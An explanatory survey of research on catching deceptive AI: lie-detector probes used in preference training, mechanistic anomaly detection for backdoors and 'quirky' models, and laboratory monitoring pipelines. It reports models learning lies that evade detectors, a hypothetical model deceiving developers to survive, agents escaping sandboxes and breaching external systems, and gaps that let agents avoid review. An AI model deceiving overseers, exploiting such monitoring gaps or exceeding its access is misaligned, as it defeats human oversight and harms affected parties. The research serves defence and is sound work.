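Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of model size between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A larger model might give the probe a clearer signal, but it might also be better at exploiting the probe's mistakes. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size in Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They used on-policy training and adjusted the penalty so that models of every size moved about equally far from their reference models.

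With the detector's true positive rate (TPR) set at 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier decline. The researchers ran few experiments on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, but the Llama trend holds without it at TPRs of 80% or more.

This result is encouraging for SOLiD, but it doesn't mean that detectors become harder to fool as models grow, because the larger models were more honest to begin with. Before this training, the judge rated around 80% of the smallest models' answers as deceptive, compared with less than 20% for the largest. Small models often made up details that the prompt did not support, which is closer to confabulation than to lying. Some of the fall from 34% to 14% therefore probably comes from larger models making fewer things up.

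Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to separate the influences statistically. In most of their comparisons, the reference model's own rate of undetected deception mattered about as much as how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies. At true positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models favoured such lies more strongly, but the larger language models were also more honest, which outweighed this effect. This might not hold for a model that starts out with a reason to deceive.

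### How 14% can get past a detector that catches 99%

The 99% is the share of the dataset's ready-made lies that the detector flagged when it sorted answers for labelling, while the 14% is a share of all the answers the trained model later wrote, including honest ones.

Training happens between the two measurements and rewards lies that the detector misses, so the lies that remain are selected for evading it. At TPRs of 90% or more, the trained models told few lies that the detector caught, so most of their remaining lies must have been ones it missed. Its TPR on those remaining lies was therefore far below 99%.

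In one published example of such a lie, an assistant knows that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against, and she asks it how the preparations are going. One trained model answers that everything is in good shape, which the detector scores at 1.0000. Another model's answer mentions police patrols and counter-protesters but leaves out the leak. That answer scores 0.0009, lower than the 0.0043 for an honest answer that discloses the leak.

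To compare all their models on the same basis, the researchers also used a stricter cut-off when counting undetected lies, treating a lie as detected only if it scored above 0.999. In Cundy and Gleave's study, that cut-off corresponded to a TPR of about 80%, so a detector set to catch 99% of lies would need a lower one. Some of the 14% would probably have been flagged at the labelling threshold.

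Some of the measured deception may also be error. The GPT-4o judge agreed with a person on 86% of 50 test answers, so it could have mislabelled a fair number of the answers to the 200 prompts behind each result. The penalty that keeps a model close to its reference model also preserves some of the reference model's deception.

### Doing without the expert

A cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, gives every flagged answer −1 point without having an expert check whether it is a lie. In a set of 60,000 honest and 60,000 deceptive answers, a detector that catches 80% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would save 48,600 expert reviews. Developers still need expert labels to train the detector, and low-cost labellers still judge the unflagged answers.

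In SOLiD-Defer, the detector replaces the expert on flagged answers instead of selecting them for expert review. The two versions treat caught and missed lies identically and differ only when the detector flags an honest answer. An expert would recognise the mistake and restore the answer's 1 point, but SOLiD-Defer punishes the answer as a lie.

In Cundy and Gleave's early results, the cheap variant did about as well as the original at TPRs between 50% and 90%, but deception rose again above 90%, possibly because the reward model learned more from the false alarms about how the detector worked. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this rise. In their experiments, both versions ended with undetected deception of roughly 10% to 20% at TPRs of 90% or more. The result held even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers. They suggest, but did not test, that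 plainly honest answers still received higher rewards than ambiguous ones, which kept pushing the model towards honesty.

In their own summary of the research, Hollinsworth and colleagues nevertheless recommend the cheap variant only when false alarms are rare. That seems wise, because the experiments measured honesty but not how well answers help the user, which DolusChat does not score. A model penalized for half of its honest answers might learn to avoid subjects that set off the detector, and the deception rate alone would not show this.

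### The price of training the detector on the wrong data

Developers often have no labelled lies from the task at hand, so they have to train the detector on other data. The resulting difference between the training data and the data the detector judges is called distribution shift. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested its effects by training probes on the honesty benchmark MASK and on TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple true and false statements, then applying them to DolusChat.

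These probes led to about as little undetected deception as the matched probe, but they raised many more false alarms. The table applies the published FPRs, at a TPR of 90%, to 100,000 honest answers. The last two columns assume that each review takes five minutes and that the detector catches 900 of another 1,000 answers that are lies.

| Subject model and detector's training data | Honest answers flagged | Time spent on false alarms | Flags that are real lies |
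|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DolusChat | 300 | 25 hours | 75% |
| Llama, MASK | 3,700 | about 310 hours | 20% |
| Llama, TrueFalseFacts | 14,000 | about 1,170 hours | 6% |
| Qwen, DolusChat | 1,900 | about 160 hours | 32% |
| Qwen, MASK | 43,000–67,000 | about 3,600–5,600 hours | 1–2% |

For Llama, training the detector on the wrong data multiplies the wasted expert time by 12 or by 47. For Qwen, experts would have to read about half of the honest answers, so SOLiD would save little compared with checking every answer. The comparison also favours the mismatched detectors because it holds their TPR at 90%. A developer without labelled lies from the new task could not measure the TPR on that task, so would not know whether the threshold was too high.

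Even a subtle shift in the data can make a probe raise many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama write its own honest and deceptive answers to the DolusChat questions, then scored them with a probe trained on the original answers, which other models had written. Although the questions and the kind of deception were the same, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model flagged more than half of the honest answers at high true positive rates. A probe trained on Llama's own answers raised far fewer false alarms, so the researchers advise matching the training text to the text being scored by source as well as subject.

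The researchers collected most of Llama's lies by instructing it to deceive, but in a minority of cases it deceived without being asked. At its working threshold, the detector flagged only 9% of these unprompted lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of them misled by omission or euphemism, and a few disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did, so some may not count as lies. Still, unprompted deception is what a developer most wants to remove, and these figures suggest that a probe trained mainly on instructed lies could miss most of it and pass it to the cheap labeller.

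### Does training against a detector teach concealment?

A model could conceal a lie by changing its answer or the activations that accompany it. SOLiD gives it little opportunity to use the activations, because the probe reads those of the original model, which stay fixed, and affects training only through the labels. The model therefore has to evade the probe through its answers. Cundy and Gleave found that their probe mostly responded to whether an answer was true but also relied somewhat on its wording, which GRPO could exploit.

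Developers could instead use a detector directly in reinforcement learning, lowering the reward whenever it flags the model's current activations or reasoning. This puts more direct pressure on the signal that the detector reads. Cundy and Gleave describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. The model's reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor.

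FAR.AI's "Obfuscation Atlas", a 2026 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, studied the same danger with probes. As Hollinsworth and colleagues summarise it, putting deception probes directly into the training loop can also lead to obfuscation, but a strong enough penalty for diverging from the reference model, or a large enough weight on the probe's penalty, prevents it. Developers can therefore influence the risk of concealment, at least in the settings tested so far. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that SOLiD avoids the problem by keeping the probe out of the loop. This claim is too strong, because the reward model learns to imitate the probe's outputs, and Cundy and Gleave's evasive models were trained this way.

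Passing a lie detector that was used in a model's training is also poor evidence that the model is honest. With the 405-billion-parameter Llama, at least 14% of the answers that passed the evaluation cut-off were deceptive, although the detector had caught 99% of the lies in the training data. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitors out of the labelling process to check whether the model has adapted. A new probe of the same design may not be different enough for this purpose. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes on the activations of the finished 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, the rates of undetected deception barely changed.

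The researchers acknowledge that a monitor that reads text would easily spot the lies in this dataset and would outperform their probes. Every fact the model might hide is in its prompt, so a monitor given the same prompt can compare the answer with the facts. Probes would be more valuable when the model knows something the monitor can't see, but neither paper tests this.

The training data was artificial too, since every comparison was between an honest answer and a deceptive one, while real labellers mostly compare honest answers that differ in quality. Hollinsworth and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which developers increasingly train with rewards for answers that a program can check instead of human preferences. A monitor could read such a model's chain of thought as well as its activations, but the researchers warn that long reasoning may make deception harder to detect,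 and that training against the detector could teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

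## Anomaly detection inside the model

A probe trained on labelled lies, or a monitor given a description of the misbehaviour to look for, can miss a failure that nobody anticipated. Anomaly detection needs only examples of the model working properly. The detector learns what the model's internals look like in those cases and flags new cases that look different.

### A diamond on camera

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, set out the idea in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Suppose a model is excellent at predicting what the cameras in a diamond vault will show over the next hour. The owner considers a security plan, and the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view. The predicted images would be the same whether the diamond will really be there or a thief will tamper with the cameras or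 leave a fake. The model may well contain information about which of these will happen, because predicting the footage requires keeping track of events in the vault, but its output doesn't reveal it.

Researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Training the model to answer "Is the diamond safe?" on cases that people can check may not solve this, because in those cases the true answer always matches what a person watching the cameras would conclude. The training could therefore produce a model that reports what a person would believe, and that model would answer "yes" whenever a thief had fooled the cameras.

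Christiano instead proposes collecting cases in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. In these cases, the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe for a normal reason, roughly that the diamond stays where it is and keeps reflecting light. For each new case, the detector checks whether the same reason explains the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames of video, the images still match, but the normal reason no longer applies because the diamond did not stay where it was.

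Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs. A model can process a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary-looking input in a strange way. The method doesn't require examples of theft or an understanding of how the model represents diamonds. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* uses the second point to distinguish it from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to make a network's workings understandable to people.

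The same method might catch a model that deceives its developers. ARC's essay describes a hypothetical model that gives honest answers during training only because it calculates that its survival depends on them, and lies after release when lying serves its goal. The lies might look as good as the honest answers, but a different calculation would produce them. If the method flags a lie, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case, unless even a brief shutdown would cause a catastrophe.

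### What counts as a reason

To make this work in the worst case, ARC wanted a definition of "reason" that a computer could check. It proposes finding an explanation of how the network's weights produce the normal behaviour on the trusted cases, then testing how much of that explanation is needed to account for the network's behaviour on a new case.

Suppose the explanation contains three mechanisms:

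| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A guard stops the thief | 9.9% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

The developers don't know which mechanisms are bad, but they prepared the trusted cases carefully and are confident that bad mechanisms account for less than a small share ε of those cases, say 0.5%. The detector considers every partial explanation that still covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. Such an explanation can leave out the tampering but not the guard. If the diamond appears safe in a new case because of tampering, at least one of these explanations fails to account for it, and the detector flags the case. If a guard stopped the thief, they all account for the case, and the detector passes it. The detector would also wrongly flag a new case produced by a harmless mechanism that accounts for only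 0.3% of the trusted cases.

The proposal lacks a definition of "explanation" that works for a neural network. ARC was trying to develop one from heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but remain open to revision. ARC also needed a way to find the explanations, and it acknowledged that there was a good chance this was impossible.

The approach assumes that a computer can efficiently tell different mechanisms apart. In the online discussion of the essay, Christiano illustrated this with a test for prime numbers, which checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every whole number x, but so does 561, which is not prime (it equals 3 × 11 × 17). A number can therefore pass because it is prime or by a rare coincidence, and a slightly different test distinguishes the two. Christiano knew of no clear case where a computer could not efficiently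 tell two distinct mechanisms apart, but he had no general argument that this is always possible.

### From reasons to distances

Researchers who wanted to run experiments replaced the "reason" with something they could already measure, usually the model's activations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose trusted inputs on which people are confident that the model behaves normally.
2. Run the model on them and record internal features, such as the activations at one layer.
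3. Calculate the average of each feature and how the features vary together.
4. Score each new input by how far its features lie from this normal pattern.
5. Flag inputs above a threshold, for example one that only 5% of trusted inputs exceed.

The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the new input and μ is their average over the trusted inputs. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how strongly it varies with the others. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, makes a deviation count for more if the trusted inputs vary little in that direction.

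Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same ordinary distance from the average. For (1, 1), D² is (1 + 1 − 1.8) / 0.19, or about 1.05. For (1, −1), it is (1 + 1 + 1.8) / 0.19, or 20, because the combination of values is very unusual, although neither value is unusual by itself. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution on normal inputs, 59% of those inputs score above 1.05, and fewer than one in 20,000 score above 20. A threshold of about 9.2 would flag 1% of normal inputs.

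A large distance is only a proxy for an unusual reason, and it doesn't show what is wrong. A monitor can report that an agent deleted a file without permission, but an anomaly detector can only flag that the model's processing was atypical, and a reviewer still has to find out whether that matters. Anomaly detectors are therefore useful for triage, or for blocking actions when a false alarm would do little harm.

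### The vault as a computer program

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond story into a test. Each text in its four datasets comes with several measurements of whether some result occurred. The measurements are always right in the trusted part of each dataset, but in the untrusted part they sometimes all indicate success when there was none, and the detector's developer doesn't know in which cases.

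In one dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program and initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and the program then measures the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and prints a description of them. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. Other code makes the shine reading match a diamond's and makes the program print "Diamond". All three measurements therefore indicate that the diamond is still in the vault.

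The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. All three measurements are positive in half of the untrusted programs, and in a fifth of those the diamond is missing. The aim is to rank the programs that kept the diamond above those with positive measurements but no diamond. Another dataset contains stories about an AI with a profit target. In some of them, the AI plans to deceive an auditor with a forged bank website instead of earning the money.

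The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the maximum. It was easy to train a model to tell whether the diamond was in the vault when the correct labels were available, so the difficulty lay in getting the model to make this distinction without them. Roger and colleagues also wrote or generated all the tampering themselves, so the benchmark measures whether a model can recognise tampering in a text, not whether a detector catches a model that tampers.

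### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) studied models that give unreliable answers themselves. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, when asked whether a city was in the northern hemisphere, a model answering as Bob checked whether the city was east of Greenwich. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so looking for wrong answers doesn't catch every use of it. The study included 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of 12 tasks and eight base models.

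Mallen and Belrose fitted their detector to Alice's easiest questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. This setup imitates a situation where people can check only easy work. The detector scored the outputs of probes at every layer by Mahalanobis distance. Its average AUROC was 0.94, with near-perfect scores on arithmetic and 0.78 on science questions.

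The models' activations also held some information about the correct answers when the models answered as Bob. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions predicted the correct answers to Bob's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.72, compared with 0.59 for the models' own answers. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both with methods that examined the model's internals and with methods that did not.

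A weakness of the 0.94 result is that every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by registering that the name was missing. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* replaced the two names with a set of Alice-like names and a set of Bob-like ones, and tested the detectors on names that did not appear in the trusted data. Detection became harder on some tasks. With Mistral 7B as the base model, the best detector that used only trusted cases averaged 0.87, and failed mainly on science questions, product reviews and a task about whether one sentence implies another. The best detector that could also analyse the whole batch of unlabelled test cases reached 0.94. A batch helps when many anomalies share a cause, as they do here, but a developer who wants to catch a failure the first time it happens has no batch of similar failures to analyse.

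EleutherAI hoped to improve anomaly detection by examining what caused a model's output. It used attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if part of the network had behaved differently. None of its attribution-based methods consistently beat simple distances between activations.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended the tests to a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They tried many kinds of feature, including activations, estimated causal effects and the outputs of sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components. Their scoring methods included the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. For each task, the table gives the highest AUROC in their overall summary.

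| Question | Bob's faulty rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Does this city have over 30,000 people? | Say yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Is this review positive? | Look for positive words | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Say yes if it is east of Greenwich | 0.95 | 0.58 |
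| Is this answer to a science question right? | Check whether it appears in the accompanying text | 0.64 | 0.57 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Averaged over tasks, the best detector that had seen only trusted cases scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Some of Llama's scores were low because it had not properly learned Bob's rule for the hemisphere and science questions, which left little to detect. But it had learned the rules for city populations and reviews, and detection was still poor on both.

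Trying more methods helped less than one might expect, because the detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors based on causal effects differed more, but simply combining them with the others did not improve the results. Detection depended largely on the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, which was smaller in Llama. In a second update, EleutherAI called the results discouraging because a model could apparently develop important anomalous behaviour that the detectors would not reliably catch. It made the work a lower priority.

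### Changing the weights to find a shared mechanism

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a method that doesn't compare activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the loss, which measures how poorly the altered model predicts a given answer. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. For a new input, the method uses the unaltered model's output as the answer, so nobody has to know the correct one.

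Suppose three changes to the weights give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on a trusted input. If the same changes give losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 on a new input, the correlation between the two sets of losses is almost 1. If they give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the correlation is about −0.05. The detector averages these correlations over all the trusted inputs and flags the new input if the average is low.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a first test because researchers know exactly when the unusual mechanism is active. The table shows the AUROC on fully trained models.

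| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best method using activations | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, a fixed phrase | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B, a fixed phrase | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2B, a biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2B, trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show how poorly the Mahalanobis distance can do when the trigger depends on meaning or when training has disguised the activations. The new method did not have this weakness, but Keenan and colleagues did not report testing it against a model trained to evade it.

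Their theory also explains why the method may work especially well on backdoors. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should rely mostly on aspects of the weights that ordinary answers don't depend on. Random changes to the weights then affect the backdoor separately from the mechanism behind ordinary answers. A model that lies using the same knowledge and planning it uses for honest work might show no such separation.

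Results on image classifiers suggest another limit, which is that defences help less when attackers alter less of the training data. Keenan and colleagues scored defences by how much they reduced successful attacks, minus any loss of ordinary accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit. When attackers had altered 5% of the training data, the new method scored 0.93 and the best rival 0.83. When they had altered only 0.1%, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

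The method also needs far more computation than a single run of the model. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first running an activation-based detector that needs less computation, with a low threshold, and then applying the method only to the cases that detector flags. The combination can't catch what the first detector misses, though, and the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on the software-engineer backdoor.

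All of these successes come from model organisms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model for a narrow purpose biases its activations strongly enough to reveal what the training was about. Faults that arise in ordinary training may leave fainter traces.

### When unusual and harmful come apart

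Even a perfect anomaly detector would only detect unusual processing, which can be harmless or even good. In the vault example, if nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted cases, a clever defence against the first real thief is as novel as tampering with the cameras, and the detector may flag both. One commenter on Christiano's essay considered this the typical case. People want capable AI for problems such as finding a new cancer drug, and no trusted example shows a patient recovering because of a drug that didn't exist when the examples were collected.

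Christiano replied that the patient's recovery may have a new cause as long as the patient *appears* healthy for the normal reason, that they are healthy. To tell a new cause of health from a new cause of apparent health, ARC suggests using several measurements. If a guard stops the thief, the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with both sensors, they agree for a different reason. The detector would accept a new cause of the diamond's safety but not a new cause of the agreement between the sensors. This is a good answer in principle, but ARC had set the idea aside until it had a workable definition of an explanation, and distances between activations can't distinguish the two cases.

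In the science questions, more than 99% of the trusted statements were true and more than 99% of the hard test statements were false, so even Alice's ordinary, harmless answers differed sharply from the trusted data. That imbalance was an accident, but agents constantly face tasks unlike earlier ones. A threshold that flags 5% of trusted inputs could flag far more of an agent's real work. If the detector blocked everything it flagged, it could stop a model from doing original work.

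A failure can also be present in the trusted cases from the start. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only where people can't check them. People would verify the easy answers and trust them, and the detector would learn the bad mechanism as normal. Small mistakes in choosing trusted cases seem to matter less. Keenan and colleagues found that their method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted inputs contained the same trigger as the attacks, but this doesn't help if the fault lies behind every trusted answer.

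Christiano has a partial reply to this too. Suppose a model considers before each answer whether to tell the truth, and in the trusted cases always decides to. A partial explanation can replace that decision with a fixed "tell the truth" and still account for all the trusted behaviour. It can't account for a later decision to lie, so the detector would flag that answer even though the model had been scheming all along. But this depends on a kind of explanation that ARC was still trying to define, and it would not catch a model that was already misleading people in the trusted cases without their noticing.

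The hardest cases for the approach are harmful acts that arise from the same mechanisms as normal behavior. An agent that uses a password without permission to finish a task may be relying on the same persistence that makes it useful. A model that writes a persuasive message for a fraudster may process the request much as it would a request for an advertisement. The product-review task, on which detectors did badly with both models, may be a mild example, because looking for positive words is part of how anyone would judge a review.

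Ramana Kumar raised a subtler version in the discussion of the essay. The model's concept of a stable object might differ slightly from a person's, so the normal explanation could still hold when the diamond had gone. Christiano had not been able to construct such a case and thought it might be impossible. But this defence only concerns whether a prediction matches the world. If a model predicts the world correctly and then acts badly in it, developers still need a monitor or a person who can recognise the harm.

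### What is known about more capable models

Nobody has established whether anomaly detection gets better or worse as models become more capable. Mallen and Belrose found no significant variation in detection across models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Johnston and colleagues found worse detection on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less capable Mistral 7B, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and Llama had learned some of the faulty rules less strongly. They note that Bai and colleagues found the opposite in 2022, with unusual requests easier to detect using larger models. Detecting unusual requests is a different task, though, since an unusual request need not produce unusual reasoning.

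Keenan and colleagues report that the newer method is similarly accurate on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and they leave larger models to future research. All of these language models are small by 2026 standards, and the tasks consist mostly of yes-or-no questions and fixed replies to a trigger. None of the experiments involved an agent working for hours with software tools.

Greater capability could make anomalies easier or harder to detect. A more capable model might represent truth and falsehood more distinctly, which would make a switch between them easier to detect. But it would also have more ways of solving a problem, so a larger share of its good work would look unlike anything in the trusted set. People could also check a smaller share of its work, which would leave fewer cases for that set.

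## Several detectors combined in laboratories' monitoring systems

Companies that monitor their own AI agents combine several kinds of detector, because one may catch a failure that another misses. OpenAI expanded its system after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and described the new version on October 29. Detectors that use little compute screen a large amount of traffic, slower ones examine whatever those flag, and people see only the remaining cases.

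### One case in OpenAI's system

If an agent taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox finds a way onto the internet, four automated stages come before a human response, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the October description.

Probes first screen the agent's activations. In an earlier version, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), they checked every token the model produced. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and tolerates false alarms, because a flag only sends the case to another model. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag.

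The case then goes to a reviewer, a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, which helps it judge whether the task allowed the agent to go online. The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

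If the reviewer flags the behaviour, an investigator takes over. The investigator is an agent that can read the subject model's whole history, check what the evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI has a security investigator, which looks for incidents that may require someone to step in, such as a sandbox escape, and an alignment investigator, which looks for behaviour worth studying.

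For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records and other logs. The transcript might show only that the agent tried to contact an outside server, while the network records could show whether it succeeded. This investigation determines whether to alert a person. Top-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

| Stage | What it reads | What it passes on | Main cost |
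|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Activations | Flagged cases and a random 5% of the rest | A little computation on all the traffic they screen |
| Reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases | A language model's reading of each case |
| Investigator | The agent's full history, and the results of any code it runs | Cases that may need action or study | An agent's work on each case |
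| Automated investigation | The transcript, network records and other logs | Cases that need a person | More computation, for sensitive work only |
| People | The alert and the evidence | A decision to dismiss it or stop the work | Staff time and interrupted research |

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation it used to run the monitored models. Sending every case to an investigator would presumably cost far more.

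Because of the probes' sensitivity, OpenAI skips them for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of Codex, and sends this traffic straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks it at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. An agent can do a lot in one turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

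OpenAI can stop a research job through Control Room, a central switch that it introduced in November. Each job has an ID, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. Either a person or a monitoring system can send the instruction. If Control Room breaks down, no job can get further output.

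### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those using GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, though OpenAI attributes part of the difference to a prompt it had optimised for Sol. The October description gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how many of the test cases the system missed.

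OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour of the July agents in the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

The comparison with July partly compares monitoring with no monitoring, because the incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. OpenAI had already claimed in its August technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the incident. Extending those safeguards to evaluations was therefore an improvement, whatever the replay shows about the quality of the new detectors.

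The replay is weak evidence about the next incident. OpenAI ran it itself, without published independent validation, on behaviour it had already spent weeks studying. The agents had also been conspicuous. According to OpenAI's timeline, their heavy activity shut down an internal software service on July 4. On July 10, when an agent found working Hugging Face credentials, its chain of thought included the words "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" A monitor that reads reasoning should catch agents like these much more easily than a quiet agent with an innocent explanation.

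An alarm might not have prevented the breach either. Staff had already received one in June and let the evaluation continue. On July 8, they rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access, but the agents regained internet access the same day. A 30-hour warning would have helped only if staff had understood what was happening and closed the right security gap.

An incident on September 20 provides better evidence because nobody planned it. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

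This is one success, so it can't establish a true positive rate. Eighteen minutes passed before anyone looked at the case, and a switch that takes 35 seconds can't shorten that delay. An agent that needs only a few minutes to do serious damage would have finished by then, so OpenAI still depends on sandboxes to limit what an agent can do before anyone reacts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

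### Alerts that wait until morning

The four stages leave too many false alarms for OpenAI to call staff at any hour about every alert. It calls them at night only about its most advanced training runs. For other traffic, alerts go to staff only during working hours, and for internal Codex use OpenAI has switched these calls off.

An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, twice as long as the head start in the replay. Because the July incident began in an evaluation rather than a training run, these rules could have delayed the response even if the monitors had worked perfectly.

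OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. In August, it already expected its teams to pause the work if they could not rule out a real problem within that time. The new safeguard would pause the work even if nobody was awake, but it would also stop harmless work whenever a false alarm went unanswered.

Monitoring is also incomplete. OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most work by models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. For customers, it monitors tool use by models above its critical cybersecurity threshold, but not through every API. OpenAI also honors agreements not to retain customers' data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

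The customer version can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive alerts, but cases are not routinely sent to OpenAI's staff. Detectors used inside the company mainly select what people review, while those used outside it often make the decision themselves.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that monitoring could reach only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents using GPT-5.5 or stronger models, and they found ways for agents to avoid review. OpenAI first told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. It later said that it had fixed most and was still working on one, and METR corrected its summary on October 29.

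METR and Redwood examined the system as it was before the expansion and had not checked the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The public findings are therefore good evidence that gaps existed, but the absence of some other gap from the summary is only weak evidence that the system didn't have it.

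### Later review at Anthropic

Anthropic relies more on reading transcripts afterwards. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes this offline monitoring alongside measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of code changes. Diario TI (2026), comparing the three largest laboratories' disclosures, explains that the offline monitors are weaker models than the ones they monitor. A separate monitor searches training data for cheating, and Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor.

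Using a weaker model as the monitor avoids asking a potentially untrustworthy model to judge itself, but oversight is harder when the monitor is less capable than the model it oversees. Anthropic says it monitors most high-risk internal use, but doesn't give a percentage. It checks some of the remaining traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it. The cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems were in the traffic checked only by sampling.

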